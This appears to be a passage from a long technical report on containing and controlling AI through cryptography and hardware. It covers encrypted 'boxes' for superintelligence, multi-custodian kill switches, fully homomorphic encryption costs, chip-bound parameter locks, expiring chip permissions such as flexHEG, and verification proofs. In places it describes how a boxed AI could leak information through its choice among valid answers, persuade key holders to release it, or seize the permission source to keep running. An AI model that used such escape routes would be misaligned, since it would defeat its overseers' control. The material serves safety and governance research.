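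Goertzel calls distillation, here training an imitation of the controller on its instructions, "the real remaining attack". He would limit and monitor requests, and make the controller depend on constantly changing information, such as which sources the network currently trusts, so that an imitation goes out of date. Anthropic's experience with thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that monitoring would be difficult, especially in an open network.

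A quorum also gives no protection if one person can form it by registering many machines, so the scheme needs a reliable system of identity and reputation. The scheme would be weakest early on, because a copy would not be much worse than the original until the network had built up enough protected experience. A single log file that recorded the controller in readable form could undo the protection at any time.

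The scheme also does not stop an authorised group from misusing the network. Goertzel acknowledges this and wants separate screening of tasks, limits on use and a way to refuse requests. He says the network would still need working human governance, which the cryptography does not provide.

The scheme is still only a design. Goertzel describes the mathematics as barely begun, and his team is still debugging and scaling up the tools the scheme would run on. He also has a stake in the conclusion, because the scheme would remove a weakness he sees in the case for the network he is building.

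## Can an AI be trained and run while encrypted?

*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets a machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Whoever has the secret key decides which results to decrypt. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used FHE to run language models with up to eight billion parameters, but these ran roughly ten thousand times slower than they would without encryption. Nobody appears to have trained a large model this way. Unlike MPC, FHE doesn't need a group of keepers who exchange messages at every step, because a single machine can do all the computing.

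### Arithmetic on encrypted digits

This toy scheme encrypts single digits with the secret key 1,001. To encrypt a digit, its owner adds a random multiple of 10, called the *noise*, and a random multiple of the key. For example, 3 and 2 become

3 + 20 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,080

2 + 40 + 83 × 1,001 = 83,125

To decrypt, the owner divides by the key and takes the last digit of the remainder. Dividing 57,080 by 1,001 leaves 23, so the digit is 3.

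A machine without the key can add the two encrypted numbers and get 140,205. The owner divides this by 1,001, finds a remainder of 65 and reads its last digit, 5, which is 3 + 2. The machine can also multiply the encrypted numbers and get 4,744,775,000. Dividing this by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 966, so the owner reads 6, which is 3 × 2.

Without noise, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of the key, and anyone with a few of them could look for the key as their common factor. But the noise grows with each operation. The remainders 23 and 42 became 65 after the addition and 966 after the multiplication, which is almost as large as the key. If the machine multiplies the result by the encrypted 3, the remainder should be 22,218. That is larger than the key, so dividing by the key leaves 196 instead, and the owner reads 6 rather than 8, the last digit of 18.

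A longer key only postpones this failure. In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to avoid it with *bootstrapping*. The owner publishes an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is a calculation, so the machine can carry it out under encryption, using the encrypted key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same digit. The old noise is gone, and the new noise comes only from the decryption calculation. If the new noise is low enough to allow at least one more multiplication, the machine can alternate between computing and refreshing indefinitely.

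Most work on language models under encryption uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of approximate numbers into one encrypted object, a *ciphertext*, and adds or multiplies all of them at once. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of *levels*, and bootstrapping restores them. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports bootstrapping times between 11.5 and 33.5 milliseconds, depending on the graphics cards.

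### Christiano's box

The oldest proposal is the cryptographic box. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) imagines a superintelligence that would do great harm if it could, but is clever enough to design a safe successor. The operators encrypt its code and run it far away from the secret key. Its answer comes out encrypted, and they delete the AI. A checking program, also run under encryption, then tests whether the answer is the code of a provably friendly AI. The operators decrypt only the verdict, a single bit. If it is yes, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

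Any detectable effect on the world, even through heat or radio signals, would reveal something about the hidden program and so break the encryption. The same is true of the later MPC box, but here the encryption holds only if certain mathematical problems are too hard even for the AI.

The encrypted box limits how the AI can affect the world but doesn't make its thinking less powerful. Whoever holds the secret key and whoever writes the check on its output have the power.

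Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that the AI could supply a proof of friendliness, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. He conceded that merely defining friendliness in a formal language might be as hard as the original problem.

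He also suggested a more modest use: asking the AI only for answers that are unique and easy to verify, such as the prime factors of a large number. The AI can then only answer or refuse. If several answers would pass the check, the AI can influence people through which one it picks. A check that accepts 1,024 answers lets the AI send 10 bits of its own choosing, and one that accepts any working computer program lets it send far more.

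Decryption is another weak point, because a machine that uses the key may leak traces of it as radiation. Christiano suggests decrypting on a quantum computer, or shredding the key so that the AI would have to interact with the pieces to recover it.

### Trask's encrypted network

In 2017, the programmer Andrew Trask published a tutorial on training a small neural network whose parameters stay encrypted. In the flat-price model, the machine would have the area (50) and the sale price (160) unencrypted, but w and b only as ciphertexts. It would calculate an encrypted estimate, subtract it from 160 and use the encrypted error to compute encrypted corrections to w and b. These steps use only additions and multiplications, so the machine's owner can train the model without learning w or b.

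A thief who copies an encrypted network can't use its parameters or predictions without the key. The key holder can decrypt individual predictions or the whole network. The design therefore limits copying and use, and gives all the power to one person. Trask wanted the intelligence to grow without limit while a human controlled how people applied it.

Some readers objected that a superintelligence might persuade the key holder to release it. Another thought the scheme would protect the AI from people who would steal or alter it, but would do little to control the AI itself. Trask also suggested that the outside world would look encrypted to the AI. This is misleading, because encryption doesn't change what the network calculates, so it learns the same things from its training data as an ordinary network would.

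### A kill switch with many keys

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes dividing the key among custodians by secret sharing. The AI would be trained and run under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and every question and answer would need a quorum of m out of n custodians. The custodians, whose identities would be secret, would monitor the inputs and outputs. If the AI behaved badly, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible.

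If the decryption key is split among n custodians and any m of them can use it together, destroying n − m + 1 shares makes the AI permanently unusable. With seven custodians and a quorum of five, any three can do this, provided nobody has kept copies of their shares. The machine could keep calculating, but nobody could read the results. Any five can use the AI for their own purposes. A higher quorum makes misuse harder but accidental loss more likely. If all seven had to agree, losing one share would make the AI unusable.

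The scheme limits use and copying. Keeping the custodians' identities secret protects them from threats, but it also means the public cannot find out whether they are independent, or even whether they are seven different people.

A commenter argued that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would achieve nearly the same thing as encryption, and that the switch was never the weak part. The author replied that encryption also makes a stolen copy of the parameters useless, which a physical switch can't do. But the author agreed with another commenter that the custodians are the weakest point, because they have to read the AI's decrypted output to judge it.

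A machine that combines the shares of a key ends up with the complete key, which here decrypts the parameters as well as the answers. The post therefore proposes hiding this step in an *obfuscated* program, which runs normally but whose inner workings nobody can decipher.

The variety it relies on, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This doesn't ensure that a key inside a program stays hidden, so the designers would have to prove that separately for each program. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction based on well-studied assumptions, but it is a theoretical result and far too slow for a program of this kind. The kill-switch post lists the extreme computing requirements as a reason the AI could not compete commercially.

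Custodians could avoid this problem with threshold decryption, in which each applies their own share of the key to the encrypted answer and they combine only the results, so the complete key never exists in one place. But a quorum could decrypt the parameters in the same way. Obfuscation could in principle prevent that, because the obfuscated program could decrypt only answers that had passed a check, whoever asked.

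### Is the cost prohibitive?

A forum post from 2024 argues that cost rules out all such boxes. It estimates that FHE requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computing as working on unencrypted data. Special chips might reduce this to 10 to 100 times, but only after several breakthroughs, because encryption increases the data and operations required. Even at ten times, a developer would pay for ten times as much computing to train an AI that it could sell for fewer purposes. The author doubts that any company would do this voluntarily.

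The estimated range has held up well. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS and found them roughly 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones. Most of the team work for Duality Technologies, which sells encryption software, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

However, the post's formula for the cost is wrong. It gives the cost as proportional to

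λ⁴ × 2^L

where λ is a security setting and L is the depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Each extra step would then double the cost. Something like this does happen in the toy scheme without bootstrapping, where each round of multiplying results together roughly doubles the number of digits in the remainder, so the key has to be twice as long. Bootstrapping removes this problem by resetting the noise. The cost then grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, including the refreshes.

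In tests on a real model, the time for encrypted inference grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.12 seconds for a typical layer and 366.4 seconds for all 32 layers, or 33 times as long. The non-linear functions alone used an average of 40 levels per layer. If every level had doubled the running time, each additional layer would have multiplied it by about a trillion.

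The post also claims that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes around 9 seconds. On one graphics card, Fan and colleagues multiplied about 1.8 million pairs of encrypted numbers in 0.02 seconds, or 11 nanoseconds per pair. A single multiplication can't take longer than the whole batch, so it would be at least 450 times faster than the post claims. The comparison is rough because these were approximate numbers rather than exact integers, and the time doesn't include bootstrapping.

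### Language models under encryption

An encrypted language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and then generates its answer token by token. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the first pass of an eight-billion-parameter model in 134 seconds. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, also timed the generation of later tokens. Several members of this second team work for CryptoLab, which makes the FHE software they used. The developers of each system reported the times below, and every test had 128 encrypted tokens in the prompt.

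| System | Model | Graphics cards | First pass | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 134 s | not reported |
| Park and colleagues (January 2026) | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues (2026 talk) | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 5090 | 15 s | 1 s |
| Fan and colleagues (September 2026) | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | not reported |
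| You and colleagues (November 2026) | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | not reported |
| You and colleagues (November 2026) | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s | not reported |

Without encryption, the first pass takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed could do in 2 milliseconds. With encryption, it took You and colleagues 94.5 seconds on the same card, about 46,000 times as long, which is in line with the survey's estimate. At one second per token, a 500-token answer would take under nine minutes. None of the text-generating MPC systems compared earlier was nearly that fast, so MPC's reputation as the faster alternative may be out of date, although they ran on different hardware.

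Progress has been quick. Park and colleagues report that the system of Jayashankar and colleagues took 295 seconds for the first pass on eight H100 cards. About a year later, the system of You and colleagues took 25.3 seconds on the same number of H100s, almost twelve times as fast. Much of the speedup came from better software. Adding cards brings smaller gains, since eight H100s were only 3.7 times as fast as one.

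Specialized chips are a less certain source of further gains. Jayashankar and colleagues report that their system, running on ordinary graphics cards, matched CraterLake, an earlier design for a chip dedicated to FHE. Cutting a 10,000-fold overhead to between 10-fold and 100-fold would require new hardware and software that together run FHE 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than today's.

Encryption seems to reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the systems replace functions such as softmax with polynomials. When Fan and colleagues simulated their replacements without encryption, perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They report no perplexity for the encrypted model, but it predicted the expected next token in all three runs of a separate test. Al Badawi and colleagues found that accuracy stays high for models of up to eight billion parameters, but only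 a fifth of the systems they reviewed run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Park and colleagues, for example, encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens in their January test, and in their talk they call encrypting everything impractical.

### What the proposals would need

All these systems encrypt the customer's text and leave the parameters readable. This protects the customer's privacy, but the company that runs the model can still copy it, retrain it or use it however it likes. Christiano's and Trask's proposals and the one in the kill-switch post all need encrypted parameters, which require more computation.

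One reason is that encryption greatly increases the memory a model needs. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system for encrypted text generation that packs 32,768 numbers into each ciphertext. At full size, a ciphertext consists of two lists, each with 65,536 numbers of 1,763 bits, and takes up about 29 megabytes. That is around 880 bytes for each packed number, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary parameter. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter model would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, though ciphertexts with fewer levels left take up less space.

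Multiplying two encrypted matrices is also much slower than multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one. A newer scheme handles encrypted matrices directly, but Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) point out in *Terrazzo* that a straightforward version would need terabytes of graphics memory even for small language models. They are developing a system that uses less memory.

Generating text is also difficult because the model has to look up each token it chooses before it can continue, but the token is encrypted and the machine can't read it. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) proposes arranging the vocabulary so that similar words are neighbours, which makes a small error from the noise less likely to change the meaning. Park and colleagues' January times do not include choosing tokens.

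A privacy service can avoid the problem by sending each result back to the customer, who decrypts it and encrypts the next input. *Inference*, from the software company Zama, describes a design in which the customer's computer also does all the non-linear steps, which means exchanging about 18 megabytes per token for a model with a billion parameters. Neither method works for Christiano's box, because its operators must not see anything until the answer has passed the check.

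Training would take far longer than running a model. If encryption made training 10,000 times slower, a 100-day run would take about 2,700 years. At the forum post's best case of 10 to 100 times, it would still take 2.7 to 27 years. Trask's network shows that the method works in principle, but on a very small scale.

As with MPC, a developer could instead train the model normally and encrypt it afterwards, if everyone trusted the developer to delete the unencrypted copies. But a dangerous AI would then be unencrypted throughout its development, while the developer's staff read its outputs and perhaps let it use tools.

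### After decryption

As with the MPC box, the protection ends when somebody uses the answer. Checking the answer first helps only with the problems the check looks for. A software update may pass because it fixes a known fault, yet contain a new one. Encryption can make such problems harder to find, because overseers without the key cannot read the AI's reasoning or study its activations.

Under the kill-switch scheme, every action an agent takes would need approval from a quorum of custodians. If they took one minute per request, a task with 1,000 actions would take almost 17 hours, and they would be under pressure to approve requests without reading them carefully.

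Whoever controls the keys and the safety test decides whether and when to release a superintelligence. The 2024 forum post says this concentration of power could be as risky as a misaligned AI. A developer that keeps an unencrypted model on its own servers already has much of this power, but a thief or a disloyal employee can end its monopoly by copying the parameters. Encryption makes the monopoly more secure to the extent that it prevents such copying.

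As a remedy, the post proposes splitting the keys among several countries or institutions, which would run the encrypted AI jointly under MPC. It estimates that this would multiply the overhead by another factor of 100 or more. Splitting the keys spreads the power over a larger group, but a quorum could still use the AI against the other members.

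## Can parameters be tied to particular chips or to a permission that expires?

Engineers can make a model's parameters useless except on a few authorised chips. They can also design chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission. Tying parameters to chips limits copying, while an expiring permission limits the use and further training of any model the chip runs. Researchers have tested parameter locks on language models with up to eight billion parameters, but expiring permissions for AI chips exist mostly as designs and prototypes.

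### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Any digital computer that loads the same parameters can run the same model. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, pointed out that a machine can learn without its parameters having to work on other machines. It could run on analog chips, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, even though no two such chips are exactly alike.

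Suppose Ana and Ben each run the whole flat-price model on their own analog chips. Because of small manufacturing differences, Ana's chip multiplies by 10% more than its setting and Ben's by 10% less. Training moves Ana's setting to 2.73, so her chip multiplies by 3 and the model gives a price of 160 for a flat of 50 square metres. If Ben copies the 2.73, his chip multiplies by 2.46 and the price for the same flat is 133.

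Ben could easily measure and correct one wrong factor. A large network would have billions, and it would have adapted to all of them during training without anyone recording them. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A newer machine can learn by imitating the older one's outputs, but "education is a slow and painful process", according to the abstract in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

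Digital copies of a model can share knowledge by averaging the changes to their weights, as in data parallelism. This is much faster than training a student model on a teacher's text. For Pluralis-8B, one full set of weight changes took up 17.2 gigabytes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of text carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token answer carries at most about 2 kilobytes. Passing on the probabilities of the tokens the teacher didn't choose helps, but the student still has to work out its own parameters.

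A developer of mortal systems therefore couldn't train one model and run a million copies the next day. This would slow the spread of knowledge between systems without limiting how capable any of them could become. It would also stop thieves from copying the parameters, but they could still distill the model by training another system to imitate it, which is how mortal systems teach each other.

Hinton considered such hardware because it uses little energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) also describes potential for large gains in speed and cost. But digital machines can use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, which Hinton says scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Developers who adopted this restraint would therefore have to give up their best training method. *Mortal Computation* (2023) presents the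 approach more optimistically and argues that AGI may require it. If that is right, the most capable systems would be hard to copy even if nobody wanted to restrain them.

### Fingerprints and scrambled layers

A digital model is easy to copy unless its designers add protection. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three degrees of binding a model to hardware. The loosest keeps the parameters encrypted except inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. A tighter one makes the model depend on a physical fingerprint of the device. The tightest builds the parameters permanently into the chip's transistors, which presumably also rules out retraining on that chip. However, such a model exists as a file before the factory makes the chip, so anyone who obtains the file has the model without needing the chip.

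The fingerprint comes from a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), which uses accidental variations in manufacturing to give each chip its own stable pattern. In some memory circuits, for example, the pattern is which cells settle on 0 and which on 1 when the circuit powers up. The chip can derive a key from this pattern whenever it needs one, so it doesn't have to store the key.

Suppose a chip's fingerprint is 7, and the maker of the flat-price model adds 7 to both parameters, changing them from 3 and 10 to 10 and 17. That chip subtracts 7 to recover the original parameters, and the model prices the flat at 160. A chip with fingerprint 4 subtracts 4 instead, which gives parameters of 6 and 13 and a price of 313.

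*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger versions of this on a small network that sorts images into ten categories. The network's accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint, the same as before locking, and 10% with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing.

The strength of such a lock depends on how many fingerprints a thief has to try. One fingerprint the team tested is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to do a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and cards of the same family can share one. By the team's measurements, a single processor could try all of them on the test model in under four days. The search is this fast partly because a wrong key turns ordinary encrypted parameters into evenly spread noise, which a thief can recognise without running the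 model. Clifford and colleagues therefore convert the parameters before encrypting them, so that wrong keys also give plausible parameters and the thief has to test every candidate. This raises the time to about 16 days, and the difference should be greater for larger models. The power-up pattern of a graphics card's memory has more than 256 bits, far too many to search, but it varies slightly each time and needs error correction.

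They also tried milder locks that work against a change of number format. Some chips are efficient only with certain formats, so a thief may have to convert the model. During training, they minimised

loss in the permitted format + λ × (ε − loss in the forbidden format)²

where ε is a high target loss (here 5) and λ (here 1) sets how much the second term counts. One network kept 90% accuracy in a permitted 16-bit format but fell to 18% in 8-bit integers. A thief can get around this by simulating the permitted format in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model in their test. Retraining also removed some of the milder locks. Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their locks is secure on its own, and they assume that the thief has no physical access to an authorised machine.

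*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock designed for language models that relies on an extra circuit in the chip. For example, suppose one layer produces the values 2 and 5, and the next multiplies them by weights of 10 and 1 and adds the results to get 25. The maker swaps the two weights in the published file. An authorised chip swaps the values as well and still gets 25, but any other chip gets 52.

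In the real system, a secret key controls switches that rearrange values in groups of 16 at one point in the model. Language models depend heavily on a few unusually large values, so misplacing them disables the whole model. But if the thief could identify those few values, he could easily work out their correct order. Li and colleagues prevent this by using a random rotation, much like those in Pluralis's morphing, to spread the importance of those few over many values.

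On four models with four to eight billion parameters, wrong keys consistently made the model unusable. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the computation. Li and colleagues then attacked their own lock by searching for a key that would make the locked model's outputs match those of a working copy. The search put up to 86% of the protected values back in the right place when there were 256 of them, but no more than 38% when there were 8,192. However, each search was limited to two hours on one workstation, and a serious thief would use far more computing time. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might distil a replacement for the entire locked block.

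Any parameter lock is also weaker when many people use the model, because parameters that leak in readable form from one authorised chip can run anywhere. If 10,000 chips each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With an expiring permission, by contrast, a thief who breaks into one chip may gain only unrestricted use of that chip.

### Chips that need a supply of keys

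*Crypto-fed Computation*, a forum post, proposes AI chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic keys. When the supply ends, the chips stop or slow to a small fraction of their normal speed. The author, who claims no expertise in this area, sketches three versions.

In the simplest design, a group of chips shares a digital wallet of tokens. For each set amount of work, a chip has to *burn* some tokens by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. An outside body can refill the wallet or let it run out. The payments appear on a public ledger, so even people with no power over the chips can see how much work the chips have paid for. The weak point is the chip's check for payment. An operator who could get a forged record past this check would get free computing, and the author doesn't know how reliably designers can prevent this.

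Another version uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip sends a controller device a signed request for a certain amount of additional work, and the controller either returns a signed permission or refuses. One controller could serve many chips, but each chip would need communication software that its owner cannot alter, which may be hard to guarantee.

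Single-use keys need less software. They rely on a *hash*, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the key is the secret number 4,711 and its hash is 902. The factory stores 902 in a list on the chip and gives 4,711 to the controller. When the chip receives 4,711, it calculates the hash, finds 902 on the list, does an hour's work and permanently erases the entry. A thief who reads the list still doesn't know the keys. Five years of continuous work would take 43,800 hourly keys, whose hashes would fill only 1.4 megabytes at the usual 32 bytes each. But the chip could never do more work than its original list allowed.

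All three versions stop the chip by default. If an AI gets out of control, people can stop it by withholding the next permission, without having to get a shutdown command through to it. To keep running, the AI would have to seize the source of the permissions. The delay depends on how many permissions the chip has in reserve, so a chip with a month's supply could run for another month. The post warns that chips could request more permissions than they need and save them up.

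### A supervisor in a sealed box

A more detailed design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues presented it in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). ARIA, a British research funding agency where two of the four authors worked at the time, commissioned the longer version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

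In this design, the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a small *guarantee processor*. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt it, keep records and block work that breaks a rule. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and can blow fuses that ruin the chip.

The processors in different enclosures can combine their records. They could then confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP without revealing how many it used or how the developer trained the model. The device wouldn't report to a regulator without its owner's permission, and it could work in a building with no internet connection.

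The permission expires because the guarantee processor has to install an update regularly, for example every three months, or it blocks the chip. It accepts only updates signed by a quorum of authorised parties, which could be states. The interval is adjustable. With three months between updates, a developer could nearly finish a 100-day training run before a new rule took effect.

FlexHEG can also tie parameters to chips. A model would leave its enclosure only in encrypted form, and only certain other enclosures could decrypt it. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a developer could then let a foreign government use a model privately without letting it copy the model or remove its safeguards.

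In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that run a program only if it carries a mathematical proof that it obeys a set of rules. As with Christiano's box, a superintelligent AI could write both the program and the proof, and people would have to trust only the proof checker and the hardware. One checker for a formal system that covers mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines of code.

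They also have to choose the right rules. It is fairly easy to state formally that nobody may enter a computer system without valid credentials, but much harder to specify that a program must not cause a catastrophe. Tegmark and Omohundro think that neural networks are too messy to verify, so other AI systems would have to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. If that is impossible for language models, a chip that strictly enforced their plan couldn't run one.

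### Limits on the links between chips

A chip can also be built to exchange data only with certain other chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing such "fixed set" mechanisms, along with licences that work offline, before a full flexHEG exists. In the version Aguirre describes in *Keep the Future Human*, the hardware contains a list of permitted partners, and the chip cannot connect to any others. This caps the size of a cluster, and therefore how much training one cluster can do in a given time.

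Suppose each set contains 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP, roughly GPT-4's total, would take a little over three years. Chips three times as fast would cut that to about a year, so the permitted sets would have to shrink as hardware improved. Aguirre acknowledges this drawback and expects that even single chips might eventually need to be controlled.

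The limit hardly affects the use of finished models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and a set of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes of memory, so a company with a thousand sets could run at least a thousand copies. Each set also needs an outside connection to receive questions and send answers, and a developer could use those connections to train one model across several sets with communication-efficient methods.

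### From phones to AI chips

Some of these techniques already block unapproved software on phones and make stolen phones useless. Chip makers sometimes sell hardware with certain features locked and unlock them remotely. Aguirre claims that the relevant AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls.

The closest existing technology is *confidential computing*, which uses a TEE to protect data while a chip processes it. Nvidia's H100 and H200 support it, but the earlier A100 does not, according to Clifford and colleagues. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on graphics chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. They also reported that Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. None of these features makes a chip stop working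 when a licence expires.

Protected hardware has known weaknesses. Encrypted parameters must be decrypted before the chip can use them, and Li and colleagues note that this leaves them open to attacks that infer secrets from physical traces. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) cites an automatic method for finding and stealing models stored on users' devices. It also says that PUFs are hard to test fairly on large numbers of devices, which has held back their adoption. A fingerprint that works on a few laboratory cards may fail as chips age, and one based on rounding errors can change with a software update and lock out the rightful owner.

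FlexHEG is at an early stage. The interim report describes work on building a proof of concept from standard components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs conceptual.

Export controls could have created demand for such hardware. The United States' AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set extensive security requirements, starting in 2026, for running controlled American models in some foreign data centres. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

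Checking where exported chips are would be a smaller step than controlling what they do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could prove they are near trusted landmarks. For example, a landmark could send a chip a request and time its signed reply. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. An owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. However, someone who extracted the chip's signing key could answer from the approved location while the chip worked elsewhere.

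### Chips without locks

These controls affect chips that people already own only if someone modifies the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding hardware to existing chips or changing only the firmware or software. Software is the easiest to distribute, but an owner with physical control of the machine has a better chance of removing it.

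Old chips would gradually matter less at the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that can handle today's largest run will, in three years, have only 1/125 of the computing power needed for the largest run then. But it will still be able to train any model it can train now, and better methods will let it train more capable ones. Locks on new hardware therefore do more to slow the leaders than to keep existing dangerous abilities from spreading.

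People could also get around the controls by buying new chips without locks. *Crypto-fed Computation* admits that customers have little reason to buy a more complicated and probably more expensive chip that lets somebody else monitor or stop their work. It suggests that governments could subsidise locked computing or make the locks a condition of exports. But a government would have to persuade nearly all of the few companies that make advanced AI chips to add locks, including any that a rival government supports, because people who want to avoid control would buy from the remaining companies.

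### Broken seals and the power to sign

A chip's owner can study it in private for years, so the flexHEG design has to resist even a state's laboratories. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were still unsure what level of security was achievable. If every chip has its own keys, opening one enclosure may unlock only that chip. But a laboratory that learned to do this reliably could repeat it on thousands of chips, so designers would also have to make each further break-in slow and expensive. A self-destruct mechanism helps with this, although Tegmark and Omohundro warn that attackers could trigger it to disable someone else's hardware.

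Whoever signs the updates has power over every chip that needs them. Requiring more of the signers to approve each update makes abuse harder, but it also lets a smaller group stop all of those chips by refusing to sign. The same trade-off applies to the custodians of a divided key. Anyone who stole enough signing keys would have the same power as the signers.

Petrie and colleagues suggest guarding against abuse by always letting owners return to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, perhaps only a limit on cluster size. The signers then couldn't force increasingly intrusive rules on owners, but they would also lose the power to switch everything off. If the signers withheld an update to stop a dangerous model, its owner could return to the minimal rules and keep running the model on a small cluster.

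## Can finished parameters be protected against further training?

Anyone who holds a model's parameters in readable form can keep training them. Cryptography can reveal changes to the parameters but can't prevent them. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist retraining, but so far their methods only make retraining harder. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes.

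### One short value for billions of parameters

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short published value that fixes a piece of data, so that people can detect a later change. A developer can commit to a whole model with a tree of hashes. For example, a model might have four parameters: 3, 10, 8 and 6. A simple stand-in for a real hash is to add three times the left number to five times the right one and keep the last two digits. The pair 3 and 10 gives 59, and the pair 8 and 6 gives 54. The same rule turns 59 and 54 into 47, which the developer publishes. If someone changes the 8 to a 9, the second pair gives 57 and the final value becomes 62.

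The tree also lets people check one parameter without going through the rest. To prove that the second parameter is 10, the developer reveals its neighbour, 3, and the other pair's 54, and anyone can recompute the 47. A tree over eight billion parameters has 33 levels, so such a proof takes 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

Other parameters that give 47 are easy to find under the toy rule, but a real hash makes this practically impossible. The developer also has to mix a secret random number into the hash of each parameter. A 16-bit parameter has only 65,536 possible values, so an outsider could otherwise try them all to find the one that matches.

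### Proving which parameters gave an answer

The company can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show customers that its server is using the committed parameters, which they can't check from the commitment alone. The company proves that some set of parameters both matches the published value and produces a given answer to a given prompt, without revealing the parameters.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. The customer can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about 100 million operations. If C is wrong, the test almost certainly fails. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar tests to hidden numbers, and covers every step of the model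 as well as the hash tree.

The customer can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes the company far more computation than running the model. The company must express each step as equations between whole numbers, and non-linear functions are awkward to express this way for much the same reason as in multi-party computation. For large language models, proving every answer routinely still takes too much computation. At a thousandfold overhead, for example, an answer that takes ten seconds to write would take almost three hours to prove on the same machine.

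Attestation takes much less computation than the proof. A chip with a trusted execution environment hashes the parameters it loads and signs that hash together with the answer. But the customer has to trust the chip, whereas the proof relies only on mathematics.

Inspectors could also recompute a random sample of answers. If they check 1% of them, an operator who uses other parameters for 500 answers has a 99.3% chance of being caught. The inspectors need a place to do this where neither side can cheat or steal secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme that could provide one. It combines special verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate centre that both sides have checked and that can run private computations. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computations today,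 but could after about five years of serious effort.

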